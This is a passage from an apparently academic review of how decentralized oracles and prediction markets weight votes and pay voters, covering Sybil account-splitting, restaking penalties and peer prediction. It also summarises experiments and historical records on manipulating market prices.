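For yes-or-no questions, there is a formula for the most accurate weights. If voters judge independently and voter i is right with probability pᵢ, her vote should have a weight proportional to

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ))

A voter who is right half the time gets no weight. One who is right 90% of the time should count about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time, and one who is right 99% of the time should count about 11 times as much. Token holdings can differ by a factor of thousands, far more than differences in knowledge could justify under this formula. When all voters are equally reliable, equal weights are best, as *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences* (2021) also finds.

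Weighting by stake is most useful when few people vote. If someone who is right 90% of the time holds most of the tokens, the verdict is right 90% of the time. A majority vote among nine equally weighted voters who are each right 60% of the time is much less accurate than that, but a vote among 101 such voters is more accurate.

There are reasons to expect large holders to know more. Strnad points out that small holders have little financial incentive to become informed. In a second version of Tsoukalas and Falk's model, people can work to improve their information, and those with more tokens do more work. They do so because they own more of the value an accurate result creates, and they would work just as hard under equal voting if they kept the same share of the gains. Everyone still does less than would be best for the group, because each person does all of her own research but receives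 only part of the benefit.

Penalties might also move tokens towards accurate voters, though UMA's would do this slowly. In the earlier example, where 30% of the stake lost a vote, a winner with 10,000 tokens gained about 4.3. At that rate she would need to win about 1,600 votes in a row to double her holding, while a newcomer could buy the same number of tokens in a day.

Stake weighting improves accuracy only if large holders know more about the particular question and their extra votes are roughly proportional to that knowledge. A holder who made her money in cryptocurrency may have no advantage in judging whether a ministry published a report. Large holders must also form their views independently and have no bets that matter more to them than the value of their tokens.

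Strnad suggests that voters could correct the weights themselves by casting only some of their votes. Someone with 10,000 tokens and little knowledge of a question might vote with 100 of them, or none. In theory this produces the ideal weights if all voters want the right answer, know how reliable they are and agree on a common scale. UMA's penalty for missed votes discourages voters from holding back votes in this way.

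Another approach is to measure knowledge directly. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) proposes that participants write and review test questions on the topic, answer some of each other's, and receive votes according to their scores, up to a limit. When people differ in knowledge, this makes the average vote more informative than under equal voting. The analysis leaves out cheating, but a group that wanted a particular verdict could share the test answers.

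Paying more people to do research doesn't necessarily make a vote more accurate. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, study representatives who vote on behalf of token holders and share a fixed budget, which limits how much research the whole group can afford. Suppose the budget can buy a total of 100 percentage points of accuracy above the 50% of a coin flip. If 11 voters share it equally, each is right about 59% of the time and their majority is right 73% of the time. If 101 voters share it, those figures fall to about 51% and 58%.

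This result favours a small group of well-paid voters, but it assumes that each extra point of accuracy takes the same effort. If basic checking is easy and further certainty takes much more work, a larger group may do better. The result applies to groups whose members all do the same amount of research.

### Voting with the expected majority

The theory so far assumes that voters want the right answer, but systems such as UMA pay them for choosing the winning one. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on the Solana blockchain, gives the basic formula: a voter with h tokens gains δh if she agrees with the majority and loses δh if she doesn't, where δ is a fixed rate.

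Suppose she holds 10,000 tokens and the rate is 0.1%, so she stands to gain or lose 10 tokens. She is 90% sure that "yes" is true but thinks "no" has a 60% chance of winning. On average, she would gain 2 tokens by voting "no" and lose 2 by voting "yes".

A well-informed voter may have good reason to expect the majority to be wrong even when everyone else is honest. Suppose that claims of a certain kind are true only 20% of the time, and that each voter's research points to the right answer 70% of the time. A voter whose research points to "yes" should raise her estimate that the claim is true from 20% to 37%, so "no" is still more likely. Honest voters will therefore vote "no" whatever they find. Someone whose research is right 90% of the time would raise her estimate to 69% and conclude that the claim is probably true, but she would also know that "yes" will lose.

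Beccuti and Schneider prove that no way of paying voters can fully solve this problem if the payments depend only on the votes and on how much research each person did. When everyone else votes "no" regardless of the evidence, their votes give no information about the truth, so the payment for a "yes" or a "no" vote can't depend on whether the claim is true. The well-informed voter will follow her evidence whichever way it points only if both votes pay the same, and then she gains nothing by being honest.

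A better payment rule can still help in other situations. Beccuti and Schneider consider a rule that divides the budget among the winning side only if that side includes a majority of the representatives. If all representatives have done the same amount of research, this rule makes honest voting the best choice for anyone who expects the others to vote honestly. But it may also allow other stable outcomes, including ones in which everyone votes the same way regardless of the evidence.

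Laziness can sustain itself in the same way. In *CountChain* (2024), a design in which voters verify reported counts, a missing vote is treated as "false". If everyone else does nothing, the remaining voter does best to do nothing too, because the verdict will be "false" whatever she finds.

A visible large holder makes the majority easier to predict. Suppose the true answer is "yes" and someone with 40% of the stake openly commits to "no". Under UMA's 65% threshold, "yes" can no longer win, and "no" needs less than half of the remaining stake. A voter who cares only about rewards should vote "no" too, even if she is certain it is false. Under a simple majority "yes" could still win, but only with more than five-sixths of the remaining stake. Rahman and colleagues warn that voters who see large holders back a false answer early may follow them for this reason.

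Secret ballots hide those early votes, but a large holder can still announce her choice. She can let anyone verify it by publishing the information that produced her hashed vote. People may also guess her choice from her past votes or from bets they can trace to her.

UMA also keeps votes secret for only one round. When a question rolls over to another round, everyone has already seen how the large holders voted, so voters lose the protection of secrecy on the questions that divide them most.

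### Splitting accounts to gain votes

A designer could try to limit the influence of large holders by giving them fewer votes per token. In the form of quadratic voting that blockchain projects have proposed, an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens, so an account with 100 times as many tokens has only 10 times as many votes. A simpler method is to cap the votes per account. Both methods fail if people can open as many accounts as they like.

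Proportional weighting doesn't have this weakness. Suppose a person has w tokens, each worth k votes, and divides them among accounts holding w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ. Her total is

kw₁ + kw₂ + … + kwₙ = kw

which is what she had before. With square roots, dividing the tokens equally among n accounts gives her

n × √(w ÷ n) = √n × √w

or √n times as many votes as one account. The table shows what this means for someone with 10,000 tokens.

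| Voting rule | Votes from one account | Votes from 100 equal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Square root of tokens | 100 | 1,000 |
| One vote per token, up to 100 per account | 100 | 10,000 |

Fees for opening accounts reduce the gain but don't remove it. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, calculate the best way to divide tokens when each account has a cost. Under the square-root rule, if an account costs one token, a holder of 10,000 tokens can open 5,000 accounts, leave one token in each, and cast 5,000 votes. If an account costs 100 tokens, she can open 50 accounts, leave 100 tokens in each, and cast 500 votes, still five times as many as from a single account.

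Their proof covers any rule that sets an account's votes by its balance alone. If a balance of *m* tokens gives an account a positive number of votes, *f*(*m*), someone with *a* tokens can fill about *a* ÷ *m* such accounts and cast about (*a* ÷ *m*) × *f*(*m*) votes, so twice the money buys about twice the votes. Fixed fees and minimum balances change how many votes each token buys, but votes still rise roughly in proportion to money. A fee that rose with each additional account could prevent this, but the system would need to know which accounts belonged to the same person.

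Bennett and colleagues tested the consequences on 50 past proposals from five organisations governed by votes of their token holders. Under a square-root rule, an attacker who split her tokens optimally between accounts would have had between 1,172 and 4,039 times as many votes as she would with a single account. In one vote at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, about $75,000 would have been enough to control $300 million. The rule makes the attack cheaper because honest holders who keep their tokens in one account lose most of their votes, while an attacker who splits hers doesn't.

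Limiting the influence of the rich therefore requires some proof that different accounts belong to different people. Even then, a rich participant could pay real people for their votes.

### Splitting a shared stake to avoid penalties

Weighting votes in proportion to stake prevents people from gaining votes by opening more accounts, but extra accounts may still let them reduce their penalties. This becomes possible when the same stake backs several services, which blockchain developers call restaking. Suppose an attacker has 200 units of cryptocurrency and needs only 100 to corrupt one service. If she uses a single account, she could lose all 200, but if she splits the money evenly between two accounts and attacks with one, she risks only 100.

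*On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2026) proves that no reasonable penalty rule can always prevent people from gaining in this way. One rule it examines takes only the stake that the attack needed from each participant. Under this rule, an attacker gains nothing by holding money back in another account, but she can gain by attacking with several accounts. In the paper's example, an attacker uses 1.5 units when 1.33 would have been enough, so she loses 1.33 and keeps 0.17. If she splits the 1.5 units across three accounts, she keeps 0.17 in each and loses only about 1 unit in total.

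Taking the same fraction from every attacking account removes the incentive to use several. But when a stake backs services that differ in how profitable they are to attack and how heavily they penalise attacks, an attacker may do better by holding back part of her stake. The impossibility proof shows that no rule can remove both incentives in all circumstances if it takes the same total from attackers who behave alike however they divide their stake, leaves them with no more attacking stake than the threshold, and never takes more than they have.

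Some shared stakes are still safe from abuse. With one service and winnings divided according to stake, the equal-fraction rule prevents both tactics. The requirement that Liu and colleagues set for a single bet also still holds, because it counts only the stake an attacker must use to win the vote, which she can't move to a safe account. Counting everything the attacker owns would overestimate the deterrent.

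### Paying for informative answers

Rewards for agreeing with the majority can punish a well-informed voter, so economists have looked for payments that encourage honesty even when nobody can check the answer. One approach is peer prediction, which *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) describes as paying each person according to how well her report predicts someone else's.

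In the earlier example, claims are true 20% of the time, and each person's evidence is right 70% of the time. If one person's evidence points to "yes", there is a 44.7% chance that another person's does too. If her evidence points to "no", the chance that the other person's points to "yes" is 33.9%. A reward for agreement would lead her to report "no" in both cases, because the other person is more likely to report "no" either way.

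Peer prediction instead converts her answer into a forecast of whether a randomly chosen peer will report "yes". The forecast is 44.7% if she reports "yes" and 33.9% if she reports "no". The system then pays her $1 minus the squared error of the forecast. When her evidence points to "yes" and her peer is honest, she can expect 75.3 cents for reporting "yes" and 74.1 cents for reporting "no". Honesty therefore pays slightly more, even though she thinks her peer will probably report "no".

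But the calculation assumes that her peer is honest. If everyone agrees to report "no" every time, each person receives about 88.5 cents, compared with an average of 76.7 cents when everyone is honest, and nobody can gain by breaking the agreement. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that some published methods have dishonest equilibria that pay more than honesty, and cites laboratory research in which participants did not always tell the truth.

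The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it also rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 40% of people say "yes" when the group predicted 25%, "yes" earns a bonus even though it is the minority answer. The reasoning is that people who hold a true but unpopular view tend to know it is unpopular, while others underestimate how many share it. A coordinated group can trigger the bonus by predicting few "yes" answers and then giving many, although its members lose some of the reward for accurate predictions.

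Using several questions makes simple collusion less profitable. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) uses methods that pay people for the statistical connection between their answers across at least two tasks. Someone who always answers "no" earns nothing because their answers show no such connection. Under the methods' assumptions, honesty pays more than nearly any other joint strategy. The exception is when everyone swaps the labels, answering "yes" whenever they mean "no", because this preserves the connection. The methods also need similar questions, and a disputed bet may have no close equivalent.

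The small rewards in these examples would not outweigh a voter's own bet on the answer. *Infochain* (2019) proves that payments based on agreement between peers can produce honest reports even when people gain from misreporting. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises a later method by Goel and colleagues that covers people who profit from a particular overall result. The method uses payments between participants to cancel that profit, and it gives stronger guarantees if some participants are honest no matter what.

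Protection against organised groups is more limited. *It Takes Two* (2024) presents a peer-prediction system for people who verify work on blockchains and shows that it can resist collusion under certain conditions, including that the colluders can't create fake identities. An attacker with fake identities might have one of her accounts checked against another. Peer prediction therefore needs the same proof of identity as quadratic voting.

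Rahman and colleagues find that betting sites have not adopted these methods, which they attribute partly to complexity and Sybil attacks. They add that the methods can fail when voters rely on the same source of information.

Song and colleagues show how serious a shared source can be with the example of paying landowners to store carbon in soil. A landowner can dry the soil before measurement, which makes most computer models of soil carbon overestimate the amount. If the models respond to dryness by different amounts, the pattern of their estimates can reveal the tampering. If they all respond equally, the estimates are the same as if the soil really contained more carbon, and no penalty based on the estimates alone can deter tampering without also discouraging real storage. Voters who all check the same hacked website are similar to models that all respond equally.

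## Controlled experiments on moving prices and paying for accuracy

Trading records show how a price moves after an attacker buys in bulk, but not how it would have moved without those purchases. Experimenters can estimate the difference by choosing at random which markets to disturb, or by running a laboratory market where they know the true answer. Nobody in these studies tried to buy the verdict that settles a market, so the studies cover only the manipulation of prices.

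### Cancelled bets at the racetrack

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at horse racing tracks and then cancelled them. Racetracks pool the money bet on all the horses and divide it, after taking a cut, among the people who backed the winner. The odds on a horse therefore depend on its share of the pool. If a horse has $10,000 of a $50,000 pool, another $1,000 raises its share from 20% to 21.6%. Other bettors see the odds change and may suspect that someone has inside information about the horse.

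To measure how other bettors reacted, Camerer compared each horse with another that had similar odds before the bet. The bets visibly moved the odds and tended slightly to attract other people's money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Camerer suggests that some bettors took the bets as information and others did not, so their reactions roughly cancelled out. An earlier draft, Camerer (1996), gave the simpler explanation that bettors did not mistake the bets for information at all.

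Because Camerer cancelled his bets, the experiment tests whether a false signal persuades others to follow, but not whether they can counter the effect of a bet that stays in place, as an attacker's bet on a prediction market normally would. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, add that Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes and that their effect disappeared within about 20. They also think that racetrack bettors may broadly agree on what the odds should be, since races are frequent and similar, and that this agreement would make them harder to mislead.

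### Laboratory markets with manipulators

In a laboratory market, the experimenter draws the true answer, gives each trader a clue and lets them trade. She knows all the clues, so she can work out what the price ought to be and compare it with the price the traders reach.

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) used an asset with three possible payouts. They told half the traders that one of the two wrong amounts was wrong and told the other half about the other, so the traders' combined information was enough to identify the payout. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push it up. According to Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, the manipulation failed because the other traders knew which way the manipulators were pushing and allowed for it. These markets also had less accuracy to lose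 than a well-functioning market, since they did not fully combine the traders' information even without manipulators, as Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) note in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*.

In an experiment by Oprea and colleagues (2007), observers watched a market and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a target value, which the experimenters had chosen without regard to the asset's true value. They tried to move prices, but they did not make the prices or the observers' guesses less accurate.

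Manipulators in both studies bore their own trading losses. Each also had a reason to leave the expensive trades to the others, because they all benefited if the price moved. An attacker who acts alone and cares little about trading losses is more dangerous, and Deck and colleagues designed their experiment around such an attacker.

They ran 20 rounds of three minutes each with eight traders, who bought and sold an asset worth 100 if a hidden event was "black" and 0 if it was "white". Each trader saw a dark or light grey signal that pointed to the right colour two-thirds of the time. If n of the eight signals are dark, the chance that the event is black is

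1 ÷ (1 + 2⁸⁻²ⁿ)

With six dark signals this is 94%, so the asset should trade at about 94. Forecasters saw the trading but no signals. They divided a budget between black and white and earned more for putting it on the right colour.

In 16 of the 20 rounds of the manipulation session, one extra participant joined the market with four times as much money as an ordinary trader, which was a third of all the money in the market. She knew the true colour. Her trading profits and losses didn't count towards her pay, which depended entirely on how much the forecasters put on the wrong colour. She received $6.25 if they split their budgets evenly and $12.50 if they put everything on the wrong colour.

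Deck and colleagues compared this session with two others that had no manipulator, including one in which traders had extra cash. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match with the price that all the signals together implied, and 0 would mean no relation to it.

| Session | Correlation of market price with the implied price | Correlation of forecasters' investments with the implied price |
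|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| No manipulator, extra cash | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Manipulator in 16 of 20 rounds | 0.02 | Between −0.37 and 0.08, depending on the forecasters' experience |

The manipulators destroyed nearly all the information in the price. Forecasters with experience from an earlier session did no better than chance, and novices did worse, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the true colour.

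Traders' open offers still held some information about the asset's value. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the offers. When manipulators were active, offers to sell outnumbered offers to buy by an average of 4.0 if the asset was worthless and by 1.9 if it was worth 100. The most successful forecasters paid attention to this difference, while the least successful followed the price. Manipulated rounds also had more trades, about 26 compared with 16. Forecasters might therefore treat unusually heavy trading as a warning, though a manipulator who knew what they were watching could post misleading offers as well.

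Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to favour the manipulator, to see whether such markets could fail at all. They ran only one session of each kind, so each row of the table describes a single group of eight traders over 20 rounds. A different group might have resisted manipulation better or worse.

Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, used a robot trader as the manipulator. In the published version, as Deck and colleagues summarise it, the robot bought early and sold late regardless of profit. It could raise the average price when the asset's value was low and some human traders knew that value, but it didn't significantly change the final price.

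### When people suspect the price

A manipulator can do damage even when the price stays accurate, if people stop trusting the price. Choo and colleagues tested this in 14 sessions at the University of Exeter. Each session had eight traders and four "managers", who watched the prices and then voted on a decision.

One of three states, X, Y or Z, was true. Four traders learned that one of the false states was false, and the other four learned the same about the other, so together they could identify the true one. They traded three contracts for two minutes, each of which paid 10 units if its state was true. The managers then chose the policy that matched X, Y or Z, or kept the status quo. The right policy paid each manager 400 units, a wrong one cost her 400, and the status quo paid 100. If p is the chance that the contract with the highest price is the true one, following the price beats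 the status quo on average when

400p − 400(1 − p) > 100

which means that p must be above 62.5%.

In some rounds, two of the eight traders stood to gain 1,000 units if the managers chose a policy that those two knew to be wrong. In seven of the sessions, everyone knew which rounds these were. In the other seven, only the two traders knew, and the rest had been told that there was a 50% chance of a round being one of them.

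| | No manipulators, and everyone knows it | No manipulators, but others are unsure | Manipulators, and everyone knows it | Manipulators, but others are unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state has the highest price | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Managers vote with the highest price | 89% | 76% | 59% | 58% |
| Managers choose the right policy | 93% | 76% | 59% | 43% |

The difference between the first two columns is the effect of suspicion alone. Prices identified the true state just as often when managers were unsure whether the market was clean, but the managers followed them less. Each manager's own vote would have earned her 237 units on average, compared with 374 if she had always voted with the highest price. When managers knew the market was clean, the figures were 312 and 343.

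With manipulators present, prices were right 75% or 68% of the time. Both figures are above 62.5%, so following the price would still have paid. The managers' actual votes were worth less than the 100 units they could have had by ignoring the market. Besides retreating to the status quo, managers cast between 21% and 30% of votes for a policy that the highest price indicated was wrong. Some of their suspicion was misplaced, since the highest price was right in 25 of the 28 manipulated markets where it was at least four times the next one.

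The results varied a good deal between sessions. In five of the 14, managers would have done better in the manipulated rounds by choosing the status quo than by following the highest price. Some of the differences are uncertain because there were only seven sessions of each kind. When managers were unsure whether a clean market was clean, the rise in votes for the status quo was statistically significant, but the fall in votes for the right policy narrowly missed the usual threshold.

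For fact-checking, this suggests that an attacker who fails to make a true claim look false might still get people to disregard the market's answer. However, the managers were students who had known the market for an hour or two and could not look up its past record or discuss the evidence. People who had watched a market perform well for years might trust it more.

### Random shocks to 817 markets

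Laboratory markets last minutes and involve a handful of people, so they can't show whether a false price survives for weeks while traders look for better information. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on Manifold, a betting site with about 10,000 active users and more than 2,000 open markets.

Manifold's users bet with a currency called mana. During the main experiment, they could buy 100 mana for a dollar and donate their winnings to charity at the same rate, but they could not withdraw them as cash. Users cared what mana was worth. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that mana would soon be worth only a tenth as much in donations, gifts to the most popular charity increased more than a hundredfold in a week. Prices on the site are also reasonably accurate. For example, events priced at about 40% have happened about 40% of the time.

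A computer program on Manifold acts as the other side of every trade. It holds y "yes" contracts and n "no" contracts and, in markets that open at 50%, sets the price of "yes" at

n ÷ (n + y)

When a trader spends x mana on "yes", the program turns the mana into x "yes" contracts and x "no" contracts. It keeps the "no" contracts and gives the trader enough "yes" contracts to leave the product of its "yes" and "no" holdings, y × n, unchanged. If the program starts with 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. A trader who spends about 106 mana receives 201 "yes" contracts and raises the price to 55%. The price stays there until someone else trades.

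Rasooly and Rozzi first worked out how traders should respond. Anyone who still thinks 50% is correct will find "no" cheap and buy it, which pushes the price back. But people dislike risk and have limited money, so each of them corrects the price only a little. In a simulation with 11 traders whose estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the price recovered only about 40% of the way. It recovered further with more traders or when they agreed from the start.

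Recovery is weaker if traders learn from the price. Rasooly and Rozzi represent this as

new belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × old belief

where λ runs from 0, for someone who ignores the price, to 1, for someone who believes it completely. If everyone has a λ of 1, they all accept the manipulated price as correct and it never recovers.

The researchers chose markets that had at least ten traders, had been open for more than a week, and would stay open for at least another month. They excluded markets where moving the price by 5 percentage points would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In the first they bought "yes" until the price rose by 5 points, in the second they bought "no" until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once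 more after 60 days. The final sample contained 817 markets.

If traders had completely undone the bets, average prices in the "yes" and "no" groups would have become equal again. The table shows how far apart they stayed, after adjusting for their prices just before the bets.

| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Share of the gap that traders had removed |
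|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 | – | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 2.9 to 8.2 | 44% |

Two months after a single 5-point push, the average price was still shifted by nearly 3 points, more than half of the original distortion. In their preregistered plan, Rasooly and Rozzi had expected a gap of about 3 points after only a week. They added the 60-day measurement later because the effect was still so strong after 30 days.

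The result is unlikely to come from chance differences between the groups, since controlling for everything else the site recorded about each market barely changed it. It also doesn't seem to come from bets in one market affecting another, because dropping closely related markets made no appreciable difference.

Traders corrected some kinds of market faster than others. Here is the gap that remained after a week in each kind.

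| Type of market | Gap in markets with more of it | Gap in markets with less of it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.041 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 0.071 |
| Same question on Metaculus (yes or no) | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.096 |
| Total trading so far | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.191 |

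Metaculus is a separate forecasting site, and a trader who can look up its estimate has less need to learn from Manifold's price. When a question also appeared on Metaculus, traders removed 47% of the gap in a week, compared with 23% for other questions. All the differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi predicted, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. They also didn't assign these characteristics at random. For example, questions that appear on both sites may be easier to research, so traders might have corrected them faster anyway.

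Even busy markets did not recover fully. In the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), traders removed 37% of the gap in the first week. Automated programs do much of the trading on Manifold and look for mispriced bets, but they did not eliminate the gap.

Mana's limited value might explain why traders left so much of the distortion in place. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this after Manifold introduced a second currency that users could exchange for dollars at roughly one to one, minus a 5% withdrawal fee. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they placed bets in 110 of the markets that used this currency. They moved prices by 4 points instead of 5 because a draft of the first study was already circulating and they worried traders would recognise the pattern. The average bet cost $15.72 and the largest $175.

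Prices in the "yes" group stayed above those in the "no" group on every day Rasooly and Rozzi measured, and the gap shrank as before. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, traders removed 43% of the gap, compared with 51% in similar mana markets. Real money therefore made no clear difference, but the sample was smaller, so a moderate difference is still possible. The experiment also ended early because Manifold closed the new markets on 13 February 2025, which left complete data for only six days.

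These markets were very small compared with the bets that UMA's voters settle. By the time the researchers began trading in them for the main experiment, total trading averaged about $19 in the mana markets and about $176 in the dollar markets. The results may not carry over to markets worth millions. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a price change of the same size might last even longer there, because reversing it would take more money and because a very expensive bet looks better informed, but nobody has tested this.

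The experiment also tested only one small bet per market. Traders may distrust a 40-point jump and reverse it, whereas a 5-point change leaves the price plausible. But an attacker could place repeated bets of different sizes, so the results may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

The 60-day prices also covered 46 markets that had already settled, where any lasting effect would mean that the bets had influenced the answer. The estimated gap in those markets was about 9 points, with a margin of error of roughly 36 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports a conclusion only about prices, not verdicts.

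### Whether a manipulator pays for better prices

Some economists argue that manipulators can make prices more accurate. An attacker who overpays offers a profit to anyone who knows better, which gives people a reason to find out the truth.

Suppose a contract is worth 30 cents and trades at 32. A trader who could sell 10,000 of them would gain $200, so she won't do research that costs $500. If a manipulator pushes the price up to 40 cents, her gain rises to $1,000, at the manipulator's expense, and the research becomes worthwhile. Once several traders have done the research, they may push the price closer to 30 cents than it was before the manipulation.

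Hanson and Oprea (2009) develop this argument mathematically in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. Their manipulator has a target price and dislikes missing it in proportion to the square of the distance, so missing by 20 cents is four times as bad as missing by 10. The other traders don't know the target. In the model, the average target has no effect on prices, because traders expect the usual push and allow for it. But greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the profits from being well informed and so encourages more traders to seek information.

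Suppose everyone expects a political campaign to push its candidate's price up by 10 cents. Traders can then subtract 10 cents. But if the push could be anything from zero to 20 cents, they can't tell how much to subtract on a given day, and someone who has studied the race can profit from their mistakes.

The laboratory markets test only part of this argument. Manipulation failed in the study by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, where everyone knew that the manipulators wanted a high price, which fits the first result. In Choo and colleagues' markets, the other traders didn't know which false state the manipulators favoured. Knowing that manipulators were present helped only a little, with the true state having the highest price 75% of the time instead of 68%.

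These experiments could not test whether manipulation attracts new research, because traders received a fixed set of clues and had no way to get more. A manipulator could add errors to the price, but other traders could not spend the money she lost on information to correct them.

Manipulation is sometimes profitable. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, the manipulators made trading profits in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active, even though those profits didn't count towards their pay. Ordinary traders lost 9% of their starting money on average, which helped fund the manipulators' profits. The manipulators could profit partly because they knew the answer and had so much money. Veiga and Vorsatz's robot had no information about the answer and still made a profit at the expense of the human traders. An attacker who controls the event she is betting on, or has inside information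 about it, may also be able to mislead the public and make money.

Manifold's traders could do their own research, but the experiment gave them very little reason to. In the example with 1,000 contracts of each kind, suppose the right price is 50%. A trader who moves it back from 55% can expect to gain about 5 mana, worth a 5-cent donation to charity, and the manipulator can expect to lose the same amount. By the same calculation, a trader who corrected the average bet in the dollar markets could expect to gain about 60 cents. That is too little to justify an afternoon of research, though a trader who already knew the answer might still make the correction.

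If the same 5-point push cost $1 million in a much larger market, undoing it would be worth about $48,000, enough to pay for serious research. This is a reason to expect larger markets to recover better, though Rasooly and Rozzi suspect the opposite. But the traders who find out the truth must have enough money to act on it and be willing to risk that money on an uncertain event. If the right price is 50%, a trader who corrects it will still lose her bet half the time.

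The argument is weaker still when traders learn from the price, because those who believe a manipulated price see no profit in betting against it. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, a computer simulation by Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), is consistent with this. A bettor with a biased view and a large share of the money in the market could shift prices temporarily, roughly in proportion to that share. The distortion was larger and lasted longer when other bettors followed the herd and learned slowly.

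The experiments support the subsidy argument only where a manipulator loses money on her trades and other people can discover the truth, recognise that the price is wrong and afford to bet against it. The first condition fails if she knows more than they do. The other conditions are hardest to meet on obscure questions with few traders and no outside estimate, where a market price would also be most useful to a fact-checker.

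### Paying people to judge correctly

Systems such as UMA also rely on money to make people judge more carefully. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea in four experiments with 3,364 Americans (*Accuracy and Social Motivations Shape Judgements of (Mis)information*, 2023). Participants judged whether political news headlines were true or false, and some could earn a small bonus for correct answers.

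The payments improved accuracy and reduced partisan bias in the judgements by about 30%. Most of the change came from participants becoming more willing to accept true headlines that favoured the other party. Without payment, conservatives were less accurate than liberals, and payment closed 52% of that gap. Some errors therefore reflected how much participants cared about being right, not only what they knew.

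The experimenters also paid some participants to identify headlines that their political allies would like, and this made the participants less accurate at judging truth. UMA pays people for matching the majority, which raises a similar concern if voters think about what their own side will say. The comparison is loose, though, because the participants predicted what their allies would like, not how those allies would vote on the facts.

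Participants in these experiments earned a bonus for judging headlines correctly, and the experimenters already knew the correct answers. No participant had a financial reason to lie, so the results can't show whether such a bonus would keep a voter honest if she had bet on a false verdict.

Forecasters in Deck and colleagues' experiment were paid for accuracy, and they earned the most, on average, by investing according to their real beliefs. Someone who thought black had an 80% chance did best by putting 85 of her 100 units on it, which paid 71 if the event was black and 15 if it was white, or 59.8 on average. Putting everything on black would have paid 58.2 on average, and an even split 50. The forecasters made useful predictions when the market was clean. When the price was manipulated, they could only guess, because the incentive could not replace the information the market had lost.

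The managers in Choo and colleagues' experiment are closer to UMA's voters, because they decided by voting and lost money if the group chose wrongly. They had no bets of their own and could not have gained from a false answer. Even so, when manipulators could be present and were, the managers chose the right policy only 43% of the time. The experimenters paid them according to the truth, whereas UMA's voters would have had to worry about one another's mistakes as well as the manipulators.

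It is also unclear how much the money contributes to accuracy. Rasooly and Rozzi cite a 2004 comparison of prediction markets by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, who concluded that having motivated and knowledgeable traders mattered more than using real money. Manifold's results in the 2022 US midterm elections support this view, since its mana prices were more accurate than the prices on the traditional prediction markets in the same comparison. People on Manifold compete for rankings and a reputation for good forecasting, and these rewards may partly replace the incentive that a stake provides elsewhere.

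## Trading records: large traders and corrupted evidence

Most experimenters have tried to move prices with small bets. People with an interest in an election have spent far more. Trading records show how far prices moved and how quickly they recovered, but rarely why someone traded.

### Election betting in New York

Between 1880 and 1944, brokers, politicians and professional gamblers in New York bet openly on elections, and newspapers printed the odds almost daily during campaigns. Betting peaked in 1916 at $158 million in year-2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. That year, Democrats complained that money was going to Wall Street to worsen Woodrow Wilson's odds and put off farmers who might have voted for him.

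Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, found 46 newspaper accusations of this kind. Nineteen were of betting heavily to move the odds. The other 27 were of either sham bets between friends or bluffs, in which someone offered a bet at misleading odds and withdrew it if anybody accepted. The sham bets and bluffs had little or no effect on prices.

The alleged real-money attacks coincided with larger price movements. In presidential races, the Democrat's price fell by about 2 points on the day of an alleged Republican attack and recovered the next day. It rose by about 12 points over two days around an alleged Democratic attack, then fell sharply and drifted back to its earlier range. When Rhode and Strumpf added state and city races, prices were still above their earlier range five days after an alleged Democratic attack, which suggests that the effects of manipulation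 lasted longer in local contests.

These figures depend on newspapers having correctly identified which bets were manipulative. Reporters were more likely to suspect manipulation after the odds had moved, and real news may have caused some of the movement. The analysis also doesn't include the size of each alleged attack, so it can't show how much money it took to move the odds by a point.

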